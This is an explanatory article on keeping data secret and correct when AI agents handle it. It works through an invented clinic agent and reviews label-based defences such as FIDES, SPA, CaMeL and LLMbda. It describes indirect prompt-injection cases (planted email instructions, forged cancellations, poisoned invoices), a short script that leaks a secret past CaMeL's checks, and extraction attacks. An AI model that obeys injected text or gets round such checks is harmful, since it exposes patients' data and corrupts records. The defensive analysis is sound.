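# Confidentiality and trustworthiness of the data AI agents handle, and what sandboxing cannot prevent

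## What it means for an agent to keep data secret, and to be right about it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input for the next request. Companies and individuals connect agents to mailboxes, customer records, source code and bank accounts, so agents often handle important data.

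Data that an agent handles can reach someone who has no right to see them, or they can be wrong, either because the agent believed something false or because it corrupted a correct record. Security engineers call protection against disclosure *confidentiality* and protection against improper change *integrity*, and a measure that provides one may not provide the other. For example, a sandbox enforces limits on the files, network addresses and system functions that a program can reach, but an agent that stays within those limits can still damage the data inside the sandbox.

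The running example is an invented clinic whose agent reads patients' emails and edits the appointment table to match. The agent has four tools: one reads the inbox, one looks up table rows, one changes or deletes a row, and one sends email.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), describes the loop that most of this field assumes. In the clinic example, it runs as follows.

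1. Instruction. The developer writes standing guidance ("you manage appointments for this clinic"), and a receptionist types the task: deal with this morning's emails.
2. Context. The program assembles all the text the model will have before it: the guidance, the task, a description of each tool, and everything that has happened so far.
3. Model output. The model produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments, for example "delete row 212".
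4. Tool call. The program reads the request and runs the function, or declines to.
5. Result. The program adds whatever the function returned to the context and goes back to step 2. The loop ends when the model gives an answer and requests no further tool.

The model has no direct access to the appointment table. It only produces text, and the program around it controls whether a request is executed. Ordinary, predictable code can therefore block the request between steps 3 and 4.

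Data enter the loop with the instruction and with every tool result. Patients' emails arrive as tool results, so people outside the clinic write part of what the model reads. Data leave through the arguments of tool calls and through the final answer. If the model runs on another company's computers, the whole context also leaves the clinic at each turn. Reading can also send data out. Costa and colleagues point out that a search on the public web may show up in the visited site's statistics.

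Change happens in two places. The model can alter data while passing them along, so that "Thursday the 14th" in an email comes out as the 15th in a tool call. And the tool can alter what the clinic has stored. Costa and colleagues write a tool as a function that takes the current data store and some arguments, and gives back a new data store and a piece of text:

tool: (data store, arguments) → (new data store, result text)

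Only the text a tool returns enters the model's context. If the delete tool returns "done", the context contains "done" whether or not the tool deleted the right row. The model can get more information only by making another call to read the table.

### Confidentiality, integrity and trustworthiness

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), a tutorial on the classical theory, explains the three traditional goals of information security with a payroll system. Confidentiality means that an employee cannot find out the boss's salary. Integrity means that employees cannot change their own salaries. Availability means that the paychecks come out on time. At the clinic, confidentiality fails when a stranger learns that Maria Keller has an appointment with the oncologist, and integrity fails when someone without permission moves that appointment. Availability fails when the receptionist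 tries to open the table on Monday and cannot. Deleting a row can violate both integrity and availability, because the change is improper and nobody can read the row afterward.

Integrity has a narrower meaning in computer security than in everyday use. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, Biba (1977) says that a system has integrity if it can be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, which doesn't imply that the code is a good one. Biba was concerned with improper modification, so a row in the appointment table can have perfect integrity in this sense and still be wrong, for instance because the receptionist, who is authorised to edit it, typed 4 pm instead of 2 pm.

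An agent that acts on what it reads needs more than that. Here, *trustworthiness of data* means integrity plus fitness for the action at hand. It depends on whether the data's source is known and whether the data are correct, still current, and about the right thing, such as the right patient and appointment. This working definition is wider than what Biba or Sandhu mean by integrity. Because it also depends on the action, an email from an unknown address is good enough evidence for answering a question about opening hours but poor evidence for cancelling an operation.

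### Two rules that mirror each other

The classical rules for both properties come from American military computing of the 1970s, where people with different clearances shared one machine. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defined a security compromise as unauthorised access to information, by a reader who lacks the clearance or has no need to know, so the definition did not cover false information.

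The Bell-LaPadula model gives every program and every file a level of secrecy. A program may read only what its level covers, and it may not write to anything less secret than its own level. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a later report in the same series, gives the reason for the second rule. If a program can read a secret file and write to a less secret one at the same time, it might copy the first into the second. The second file would then hold secret material while the system's records still listed it as less secret, and the system would have lost control of that material. The system must therefore forbid the combination. The possibility of copying is enough to justify this because, as Sandhu adds, without knowing what a program does, one has to assume that any flow that could happen does happen.

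The write rule applies to programs, not people. A person with a clearance may write an unclassified memo because the clearance already expresses trust that they will keep secrets out of it. Programs aren't trusted in this way because they may contain a Trojan horse. Sandhu's example is a text editor that works normally but also secretly copies each file for the person who wrote the editor. Bell did allow exceptions for trusted programs, if someone had shown that they would not mix secret material into less secret files. An agent belongs with the untrusted programs. Anyone who sends it an email gains some influence over what it does next, and Costa and colleagues describe the underlying models as behaving "stochastically and in weakly specified ways", which makes it hard to show that an agent meets Bell's condition.

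Biba reversed the scheme so that levels stand for reliability. A program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. The write rule blocks direct sabotage, such as a false entry in a protected database. The read rule blocks indirect sabotage, where a non-malicious program reads bad data and passes the damage on. Biba compared direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison placed in someone's food.

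| | A program may read | A program may write to | The flow this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | data no more secret than its own level | data at least as secret as its own level | secret data reaching those not cleared for them |
| Biba | data at least as reliable as its own level | data no more reliable than its own level | unreliable data influencing what must be reliable |

Biba called the strict form of the rule the "dual" of the secrecy policy. Sandhu goes further and finds no fundamental difference between the two models, because each lets information move in only one direction and the same mechanism can enforce both if the reliability scale is inverted.

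Secrecy and reliability still need separate scales. Sandhu shows that if a single level covered both, a program could read and write only at its own level, and no data would pass between levels. Real data also score differently on the two scales. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes, which many unimportant programs may read but which has to be right when the army needs it in an emergency. The clinic's opening hours are similar, since they are public but need to be right. Few people should read a patient's email, because it may contain medical details, yet anyone could have written it.

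Either rule causes problems when applied alone. Bell–LaPadula permits a program with no clearance to write into a secret file, since information then flows only upwards. Sandhu remarks that secret data "may be destroyed or damaged, perhaps accidentally" in this way, and that some versions of the model forbid writing upwards for that reason. So a system can obey its secrecy rule and still lose the data it was guarding. Biba's rule, applied strictly at the clinic, would stop the agent from doing its job. If the agent's level is high enough to edit the appointment table, it may not read the outside emails it is meant to handle. The system needs a controlled exception that lets a patient's request influence what the agent does, and it is difficult to decide how much influence to allow.

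### Schneier's case for integrity

In December 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* that integrity is neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Engineers are good at availability and are working on confidentiality, he writes, but they have "never properly solved integrity". This causes problems for AI assistants, which work from incomplete or inaccurate context, with no standard way to become more accurate and no mechanism for correcting the source of an error. Integrity makes the other two properties meaningful, he argues, because without it confidentiality gives access to the wrong data and availability gives dependable access to corrupted data.

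His remedy is to keep a person's data in a store separate from any AI system. The owner could see what an assistant was using, correct it, and prove its accuracy to a third party such as a bank. The store would have to withstand "read attacks", in which an adversary tries to learn the data, and "write attacks", in which an adversary adds to the data or changes it.

The essay contains no measurements, and Schneier discloses that he works on this kind of data store at a company called Inrupt. The historical part of his claim is still well supported. Bell and LaPadula defined compromise as disclosure alone, and Biba observed in 1977 that "security" had so far meant control over who sees classified information. Schneier uses "integrity" broadly, to include accuracy and completeness, and his meaning is closer to trustworthiness as defined above than to Biba's.

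He states the ranking too strongly. A medical record with a wrong date is still worth keeping secret, because its disclosure would still harm the patient. A better reason to think that confidentiality rests on integrity is that decisions about who may see what also depend on data. Suppose a forged email asks the clinic to update Maria Keller's contact address, and the agent makes the change. No data has leaked yet, but from then on each reminder goes to the forger, even though the software is correctly using the address on file. Biba makes a related demand that nobody unauthorised be able to modify the mechanism that checks access, which he calls the reference monitor, because otherwise its checks could not be relied on.

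### Four outcomes at the clinic

Maria Keller emails to cancel her Thursday appointment. Another patient, Martin Keller, also has an appointment that day.

In the good case, the agent deletes Maria's row and sends a short confirmation to the address in her record. Only she and the clinic's staff learn anything, and the table is correct.

The agent can also keep everything secret and be wrong. It searches for "Keller, Thursday", takes the first match and deletes Martin's row instead of Maria's. Maria receives only a confirmation that the clinic has cancelled her appointment. No one outside the clinic has learned anything about Martin, but when he arrives on Thursday, his slot will have gone to someone else.

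Next, suppose the agent deletes the correct row but pastes the search result into its reply. Maria reads that Martin Keller is seeing the urologist at eleven. The clinic has disclosed a patient's medical information, but the table is accurate, so checking it alone would not reveal the disclosure.

Finally, the agent may pick Martin's row, delete it, and tell Maria that it has cancelled the eleven o'clock appointment with the urologist. This one mistake about identity breaks both properties, because the agent used the same record to choose what to delete and what to write. Failures of the two properties therefore need not be independent, even though the properties are different.

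The clinic can end up with a wrong table and no leak even if the agent reads every word correctly. One cause is a forged message, in which someone who wants Maria's slot writes in her name and asks to cancel. The agent finds the right Maria, deletes her row and sends the confirmation to her real address. No step breaks a rule about disclosure, because the only information that leaves the clinic goes to a person entitled to have it. The table is wrong because Maria didn't send the request.

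An outdated message can do the same damage as a forged one. Suppose Maria emails on Monday to cancel her appointment. On Tuesday her plans change, and she phones the receptionist to say she will come after all. On Wednesday the agent reads Monday's email and deletes the appointment. The email is genuine, was true when she wrote it, and concerns the right patient, but it is two days old, and the agent had no reason to look for anything newer. Checking the sender's identity, which would have caught the forger, would not have prevented this deletion.

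### Prompt injection and honest error

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses the term more broadly and separates a direct form, in which the attacker types into the model's own prompt, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or file that the agent will read later. The clinic's concern is the indirect form. *SPA* attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, natural language. The program marks which part came from the user and which from a tool, but it then turns the whole conversation into a single string of text, and the model has to work out from that string whose instructions to follow.

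Suppose an email to the clinic contains, below an ordinary question about parking, an instruction to send tomorrow's appointment list to an outside address. If the model complies, the clinic has lost confidentiality. An attacker could use the same trick, and exploit the same weakness, to make the assistant delete all of Friday's appointments. A filter on outgoing email might stop the first attack but not the second, because deleting appointments doesn't send any data out.

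An attacker can sometimes succeed with false data alone, without giving the agent an instruction. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that must pay an invoice in which the attacker has put his own bank account number. The agent follows the steps its user intended, but the money goes to the attacker. If the agent stores the invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, the false account number stays in storage overnight. The forged cancellation works in the same way. It makes a request that patients are supposed to make, in the words they would use, so a detector that looks for suspicious commands would treat it as an ordinary email. This limits any defence that relies on spotting malicious text.

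An agent can make harmful mistakes without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that even when all the data are trusted, language models misread what the user wants or make unnecessary tool calls, and that the consequences can be similar to those of an attack. For example, Maria writes, "Thursday at ten is difficult, is there anything later that day?" The agent deletes the ten o'clock appointment, looks for a later one, finds the afternoon full and tells her so. Maria had only asked whether a later time was available, and would have kept the ten o'clock appointment if there was none.

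Nobody could tell this deletion from the forger's by looking at the table alone, but the remedies have little in common. Biba made a similar distinction in 1977. Some threats come from outside a subsystem, as when another program feeds it false data, and access rules can deal with those. Others come from inside, because the subsystem is malicious or, as Biba thought more likely, incorrect. He left those to program verification, which means proving in advance that a program does what it should, and his rules applied only after that proof. The clinic has no such proof for its language model. Even if it perfectly enforced who may read and who may influence every row of the table, the agent could still answer Maria's question by deleting her appointment.

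## Labels that track who may read data and who may have influenced it

The Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules give each program a fixed level. This works poorly for an agent, which may read a public web page, a patient's email and the appointment table within a minute. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data with who may read it and who may have influenced it. The program around the model uses these labels to decide whether a requested tool call may run. In May 2025 Costa and colleagues presented an agent called FIDES that works this way. Ordinary code sets the labels, so an email that misleads the model does not change the label the program gives that email.

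### How labels combine

The simplest version has two values for each property. Data are either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. Each pair has an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to":

public ⊑ secret

trusted ⊑ untrusted

These are the directions of flow that Bell–LaPadula and Biba permit. Any two labels have a *join*, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. An ordered set with this operation and its counterpart in the other direction is a *lattice*, but FIDES needs only the join.

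Combining the two pairs gives the product lattice, which has four labels. At the clinic they might apply like this:

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Public | the clinic's opening hours | a stranger's web page |
| Secret | the appointment table | a patient's email |

Data labelled (trusted, public) may flow anywhere, and data with any label may flow to (untrusted, secret). Nothing may flow directly between the appointment table and the web page in either direction, because the table is too secret for the page and the page is too unreliable for the table. If the agent writes a text that draws on both, the text gets the join of their labels:

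(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A clinic needs finer labels than "secret", since Maria may read her own record but not Martin's. FIDES can therefore label data with sets of people. Suppose Maria, the receptionist and the doctor may read text x, and Martin, the receptionist and the doctor may read text y. Only the receptionist and the doctor may read a text made from both, because its readers need permission to see each part. Anyone who may have influenced either part may also have influenced the combined text, so if Maria could have written x and Martin could have written y, the label for influence includes them both.

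readers of xy = readers of x ∩ readers of y

writers of xy = writers of x ∪ writers of y

Each time the agent combines data, the set of allowed readers stays the same or shrinks, and the set of possible writers stays the same or grows.

This tracking is coarse with a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context affected a given output. FIDES therefore treats each output as if it depended on the whole context. Once the context contains one untrusted email, every later request from that model is untrusted too. When a tool runs, its result takes the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and the stored data the tool read. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

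### Two policies for tool calls

Before running a tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones.

- The *action policy* covers consequential calls, such as deleting a row. The call may run only if the call itself and all its arguments are trusted. The call takes its label from the context in which the model chose it.
- The *reader policy* covers calls that send information somewhere. The call may run only if every recipient is among the allowed readers of that information.

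In symbols, where ℓ stands for a label:

action policy: ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = (trusted, anything)

reader policy: recipients ⊆ allowed readers of what the call sends

The reader policy alone limits only what a prompt injection can disclose. An injected email could still make the agent delete Friday's appointments or tell Maria the wrong time for her appointment.

With the action policy alone, the agent could send secret data to outsiders only if no untrusted data had influenced the decision, an arrangement researchers call *robust declassification*. For example, the receptionist might ask it to send a referral letter to an outside laboratory. Costa and colleagues assume that such a disclosure is intentional. The assumption is reasonable for the receptionist's decision to send the letter but weaker for the letter's contents, since the policy would also allow the letter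 if the model had copied in the wrong patient's results.

If the clinic enforces both policies, untrusted data can't trigger a message, and messages can reach only permitted readers. This makes the program less flexible, because it would also refuse the genuine referral until someone added the laboratory to the readers of that patient's data.

### Summarising three emails

Costa and colleagues test the idea on the small task of summarising three emails and sending the summary to someone. Suppose the emails come from three patients and the receptionist wants the summary sent to her own address. Each email's allowed readers are its sender and the receptionist. She is the only person allowed to read all three, so only she may read text derived from all of them.

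A basic planner, meaning the ordinary agent loop with labels added, puts the emails straight into the model's context.

| Step | Label of the context afterwards | Does the call pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The receptionist types the task | trusted, public | no call |
| The agent reads three emails | untrusted, receptionist only | yes, because reading changes nothing |
| The model writes a summary and asks to send it | untrusted, receptionist only | the reader policy allows it, the action policy blocks it |

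The action policy blocks the email because the labels can't rule out that one of the three patients wrote text that caused the model to send it, even though none of them did.

FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails out of the context. The program stores them under a name, such as `emails_1`, and puts only the name in the context. The model can pass the name to a tool, and the program then fills in the content. FIDES hides data this way only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive.

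To summarise the emails, FIDES uses a second, isolated model that has no tools and receives only the emails and a question about them. The first model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the *dual-LLM pattern* (LLM stands for large language model).

| Step | Label of the context afterwards | Label of the new data | Does the call pass? |
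|---|---|---|---|
| The receptionist types the task | trusted, public | – | no call |
| The agent reads three emails into `emails_1` | trusted, public | untrusted, receptionist only | yes |
| The isolated model summarises `emails_1` into `summary_1` | trusted, public | untrusted, receptionist only | yes |
| The agent sends `summary_1` to the receptionist | trusted, public | – | the reader policy allows it, the action policy depends on its form |

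In the last step, the planning model chose the call and the recipient in a trusted context, but the message is untrusted. The action policy stated above requires trusted arguments, so it blocks the email. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy that checks only the call's label, which allows the email. A patient can't cause or redirect the email under this policy but can still change what it says, for instance by including an instruction that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. The receptionist would then learn nothing about the other two emails, even though no data had leaked.

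For sending messages, the tests used an even more permissive rule that allows a call if it satisfies either the reader policy or the looser action policy. Here the reader policy also rejects messages that contain untrusted links, because opening a link can leak data. Under this rule, even the basic planner may send the receptionist her summary if it contains no untrusted links. If she wants it sent to a doctor who isn't on the emails, the rule blocks the basic planner but allows FIDES, because its decision to send came from a trusted context. Deleting an email or cancelling a calendar event always required a trusted context.

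### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. They combined each user task with every attack in the same environment and assumed that the attacker knows the agent's tools. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either.

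Two choices make that zero less surprising. AgentDojo has no labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The test therefore shows that the program enforces labels correctly, but not that a company would choose the right labels in advance. The team also inspected the attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful and dismissed some. In one dismissed type, planted text makes the agent recommend a particular hotel. FIDES does not try to prevent this, because the text neither changes which tools the agent calls nor discloses anything. The user still gets false advice, though the program can display an untrusted label beside it.

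The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last row is the unweighted average across the four environments.

| | GPT-4o, basic, no checks | GPT-4o, basic, checks | GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | o1, basic, no checks | o1, basic, checks | o1, FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
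| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and about 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The paper calls the loss of usefulness modest and reports a gap of 6.3 points with o1, but that figure compares the two planners with the checks off. The protected agent completed about 34 points fewer tasks than an unprotected one with GPT-4o, and 23 fewer with o1. Both models are now old. GPT-4o often confused the names of hidden variables or forgot to consult the isolated model, and the improvement with o1 suggests that better models will handle these variables better.

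A better model can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to block.

### Data that outlast the task

FIDES labels data while handling a single request, but an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday needs the invoice's label to persist between requests. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this case.

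SPA calls its planning model once per request, before any tool runs, to produce the whole plan. A plan may use six kinds of step: fetch a stored item, call a tool, ask an isolated model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. A checker then calculates the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any tool would receive data that are too secret or too unreliable for it. The planning model cannot revise a rejected plan, because it might keep changing an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it.

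After a successful run, SPA stores each result's value, label, and description. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the description, for example that Monday's work produced the payment details of an Acme invoice. It can refer to those details in the plan without reading them. The account number keeps its "untrusted" label when the plan fetches it, so a payment tool that requires trusted input will not accept it.

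Girrens and Wang tested SPA in 2026 with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. On AgentDojo, label checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% of 949 runs to none, but also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. When they split the benchmark's tasks into several requests, with later requests depending on earlier results, the checks reduced attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

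The rates without label checks were already close to zero, so planning before reading accounted for most of the protection in these tests. The tests also provide little evidence about delayed attacks. Attacks succeeded in only 0.6% of runs even when the planning model could read the stored values directly, which is the danger SPA is meant to remove. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attack is a weak test of poisoned storage. The case for keeping labels overnight therefore rests mainly on the invoice argument, which seems sound because the account number is no more reliable on Tuesday than it was on Monday.

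Tasks are lost because labels spread. About 53% of SPA's single-request runs with label checks ended when the checker rejected the plan, typically because one tool's output was about to be passed to another tool that required more reliable data. Storage can make this worse over time. If the clinic lets its agent copy text from patients' emails into the appointment table, those entries become untrusted. After some months, most of the table might be untrusted, and an agent that read it could not change anything.

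### Leaks through the agent's choices

A label on a message covers its contents, but people can also learn something from the fact that the agent sent it. Suppose the clinic's agent emails "please call us" only to patients with an abnormal test result. The words are harmless and might be labeled public, but anyone who knows the routine and sees the email arrive learns that the patient's result was abnormal.

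FIDES does not prevent this. Its formal guarantee is called *explicit secrecy*. Take two versions of the clinic's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and run the same fixed sequence of tool calls on both. If g is the effect of that sequence, and =ₚ means "has the same public data as", the guarantee is:

if d₁ =ₚ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₚ g(d₂)

The sequence can't copy a secret into public data, because then the two results would differ. But the definition holds the sequence fixed, so it doesn't cover what the agent's choice of calls reveals, and in the example the secret test result determines that choice. The guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer can learn from timing or message length. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because they think closing it would amount to forbidding any public output once the agent has read a secret.

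SPA covers part of it. In a SPA plan, every step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition, so an email that depends on a secret test result counts as secret. Tracking conditions correctly is difficult, though, as the history of another system shows. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, a privileged model turns the user's request into a script, and an isolated model reads the untrusted data. Girrens and Wang describe how CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and checks that record against a separate policy for each tool. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report that a script can get a secret past these checks. Their example uses a trick known since the 1970s, and in simplified form it looks like this:

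```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("the balance is high")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to false and marks it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `tmp` stays true, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The email reveals the secret because CaMeL updates a label only when an assignment runs. An attacker would find it hard to get such a script written, since CaMeL's privileged model doesn't read untrusted data, but label checks are supposed to help when that first protection fails.

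Garby and colleagues found a second leak, in the code around CaMeL. When a policy blocks a script, an ordinary loop outside the label tracking tries again. Whether the policy blocks a script can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it.

They propose LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It has commands to send text to a model, branch off a temporary conversation and clear a conversation, so programmers can build the dual-LLM pattern themselves instead of having it built into the system. Every value and every conversation has a label, and code that a model generates runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. LLMbda also stops a program before a secret condition can cause it to add to a public conversation, which fixes the flaw in the script above.

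Garby and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check their main theorem, which covers every agent written in the language. If two starting situations look the same to an observer who may see only data with certain labels, then what the observer sees at the end must also be the same, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. Since models' answers vary randomly, the theorem compares probabilities. The distance between the two distributions of visible results is at most (p₁ + p₂)/2, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the program fails to finish in the two situations, so the distance is zero for a program that always finishes.

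This is a much stronger guarantee than explicit secrecy, because it also covers what the observer could infer from the agent's decisions. It still depends on someone having labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

An agent can also disclose private data through what it leaves unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that hold one person's private data and receive requests from others. In one attack, an outsider asks the agent to clean up a list of true and invented records, and the agent reveals which are true by refusing to delete them, without ever writing down a secret. This and two related attacks obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items from an agent instructed to verify identity and ask for consent, whereas earlier attacks on the same defence had obtained at most 3.0%. The instructions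 failed because the model did not recognise that it was being asked for information, so it never began the consent procedure.

FlowSeal, a system by Shim and colleagues, moves the check out of the model's context. It intercepts every call that writes or shares something and uses labels based on where the data came from. Leakage fell to between 0 and 3.3% across eight attacks, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still relies on a model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. That model works in isolation and can't be manipulated into skipping the comparison, but it can make a mistake. The study excludes prompt injection, so FlowSeal would have to be combined with a defence against it.

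### Trusting data for one purpose

Like Biba's strict rule, the action policy would stop the clinic's agent from cancelling appointments when patients ask. Researchers call the necessary exception *endorsement*, which means that someone decides untrusted data are good enough for a particular use.

In FIDES, the planning model can ask the isolated model a question such as "does this email ask to cancel an appointment?" The software allows only a yes or no in reply, and the label records that the answer is a yes-or-no value. A policy may then accept the answer for a consequential tool call even though it is untrusted. Costa and colleagues reason that a single bit cannot carry an injected instruction. They left the feature out of their evaluation because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

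The argument works against an attacker who wants to take over the agent, but it does little against the forger who wants Maria's slot, because the forger needs only a "yes". The number of possible answers limits how much an attacker can say, but the harm depends on which actions the clinic allows based on the answer.

CXI, the system in Santos-Grueiro's *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), lets a piece of untrusted data gain authority only for one named field of one kind of call, and only after ordinary code has validated it. For example, a log written by an outsider may supply the failed file's path, but not the field recording that someone has approved the repair. CXI separately checks whether the call should happen at all, whether each sensitive field comes from an acceptable source, and whether the exact effect has authorisation. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent,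 it let through no call that lacked this authority, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks.

At the clinic, a similar rule might let an email supply the date of an appointment but require the patient's identity to come from the verified sender address. Maria could then cancel only her own appointment. A person had to think of this rule, though, and a parent who writes on behalf of a child would need another one.

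Garby and colleagues measured how much endorsement helps by running Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori tests its script on invented data until it works, then runs it on the real account. The script may contain endorsements, but the model writes them before it has seen any outside data. With Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without. With Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, it completed 64.6% and 54.2%. Each figure comes from only 48 runs, so the differences are uncertain, but they are in the expected direction, since some of the tasks require the agent to act on a file it can't trust.

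In the same study, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Randori, whose checks were always on, completed 75% with the same model. Endorsement probably explains much of Randori's lead over CaMeL with policies on.

Two attacks on Randori succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs across three models, and both were the same attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the contents and paid. LLMbda's theorem still held, because it guarantees that an endorsement can't leak secrets, but not that the endorsed data is trustworthy. Without endorsement, the program would have blocked the attacker's payment, along with every genuine payment of this kind.

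### A correct label on a wrong action

Labels record where data came from, but trusted data can still lead to a wrong action. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked a banking agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the model because outsiders could have written them, but showed it the amounts and dates, which were trusted. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the descriptions. No policy blocked the change, because the model had used only trusted data. The benchmark counted the task as a success, although the model had only guessed that the transaction was suspicious.

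Santos-Grueiro states the same limit for CXI, under which an action can be wrong even when every field in it has proper authority. Narrower labels or a stronger theorem would not change this, because neither would show whether the model understood its task.

Suppose the receptionist herself types, "Maria Keller has cancelled, please delete her Thursday appointment." Her instruction is trusted, and so are the results when the agent searches the appointment table, because only staff have edited it. The agent picks Martin's row by mistake and asks to delete it. The context and the row number are both trusted, so the call satisfies the action policy in its strictest form. The reader policy doesn't apply because the call sends nothing to anyone, so the program deletes Martin's appointment.

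## Data from a trusted source that is still wrong

The agent had correct data when it deleted Martin's appointment, but it chose the wrong row. Data can also be wrong, even from a source the clinic has approved, and labels don't show whether data are true.

An entry can be wrong from the start. Maria phones to book an appointment on the 21st, and the receptionist, who is allowed to edit the table, enters the 14th. The agent then reminds Maria of an appointment on the 14th.

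A correct entry can go out of date. Suppose the agent reads the table at nine and sees that ten o'clock is free. At five past nine the receptionist gives that slot to someone else. At ten past nine the agent offers it to Maria, because its context still contains the nine o'clock copy. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. Agents are prone to it because everything in their context is a copy, as old as the tool call that fetched it.

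An agent can also mistake which system its data describe. If the clinic opens a second branch with its own appointment table, both tables will have a row 212. The agent might find Maria's appointment in row 212 at the north branch and then send the delete request to the south branch. A patient at the south branch would lose an appointment even though both tables were accurate and current.

Finally, the agent itself may have altered the data. The receptionist asks it to regroup the week's schedule by doctor, and it changes a time while copying. Because the agent made the new schedule from the clinic's own table on the receptionist's instruction, the schedule still counts as trusted, and the next task uses the wrong time.

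### How documents change over twenty edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage of this last kind builds up. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document of a few pages, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

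Every editing task comes with its reverse, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. One example uses the accounts of a non-profit organisation:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger.
4. The next pair of edits starts from that result, including any errors in it.

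Ten such round trips make 20 edits. Laban told VentureBeat that the models don't know whether a step is forward or backward.

The score after k edits is the similarity between the original and the document at that point:

score(k) = similarity(original, document after k edits)

For each domain, a program converts the document into a structure and compares its parts. A recipe, for instance, becomes ingredients (40% of the score), steps (40%) and tips (20%). Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably. Laban and colleagues describe a score of 75% as corruption of 25% of the content, but because the score is weighted, the share of wrong entries may not be exactly a quarter.

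A model could cheat by returning the document unchanged, so the team had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts at the task. About one edit in six was only partial. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The team tested 19 models. The best three lost about 25% on average after 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The table shows a selection. A severe failure is a round trip that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

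| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
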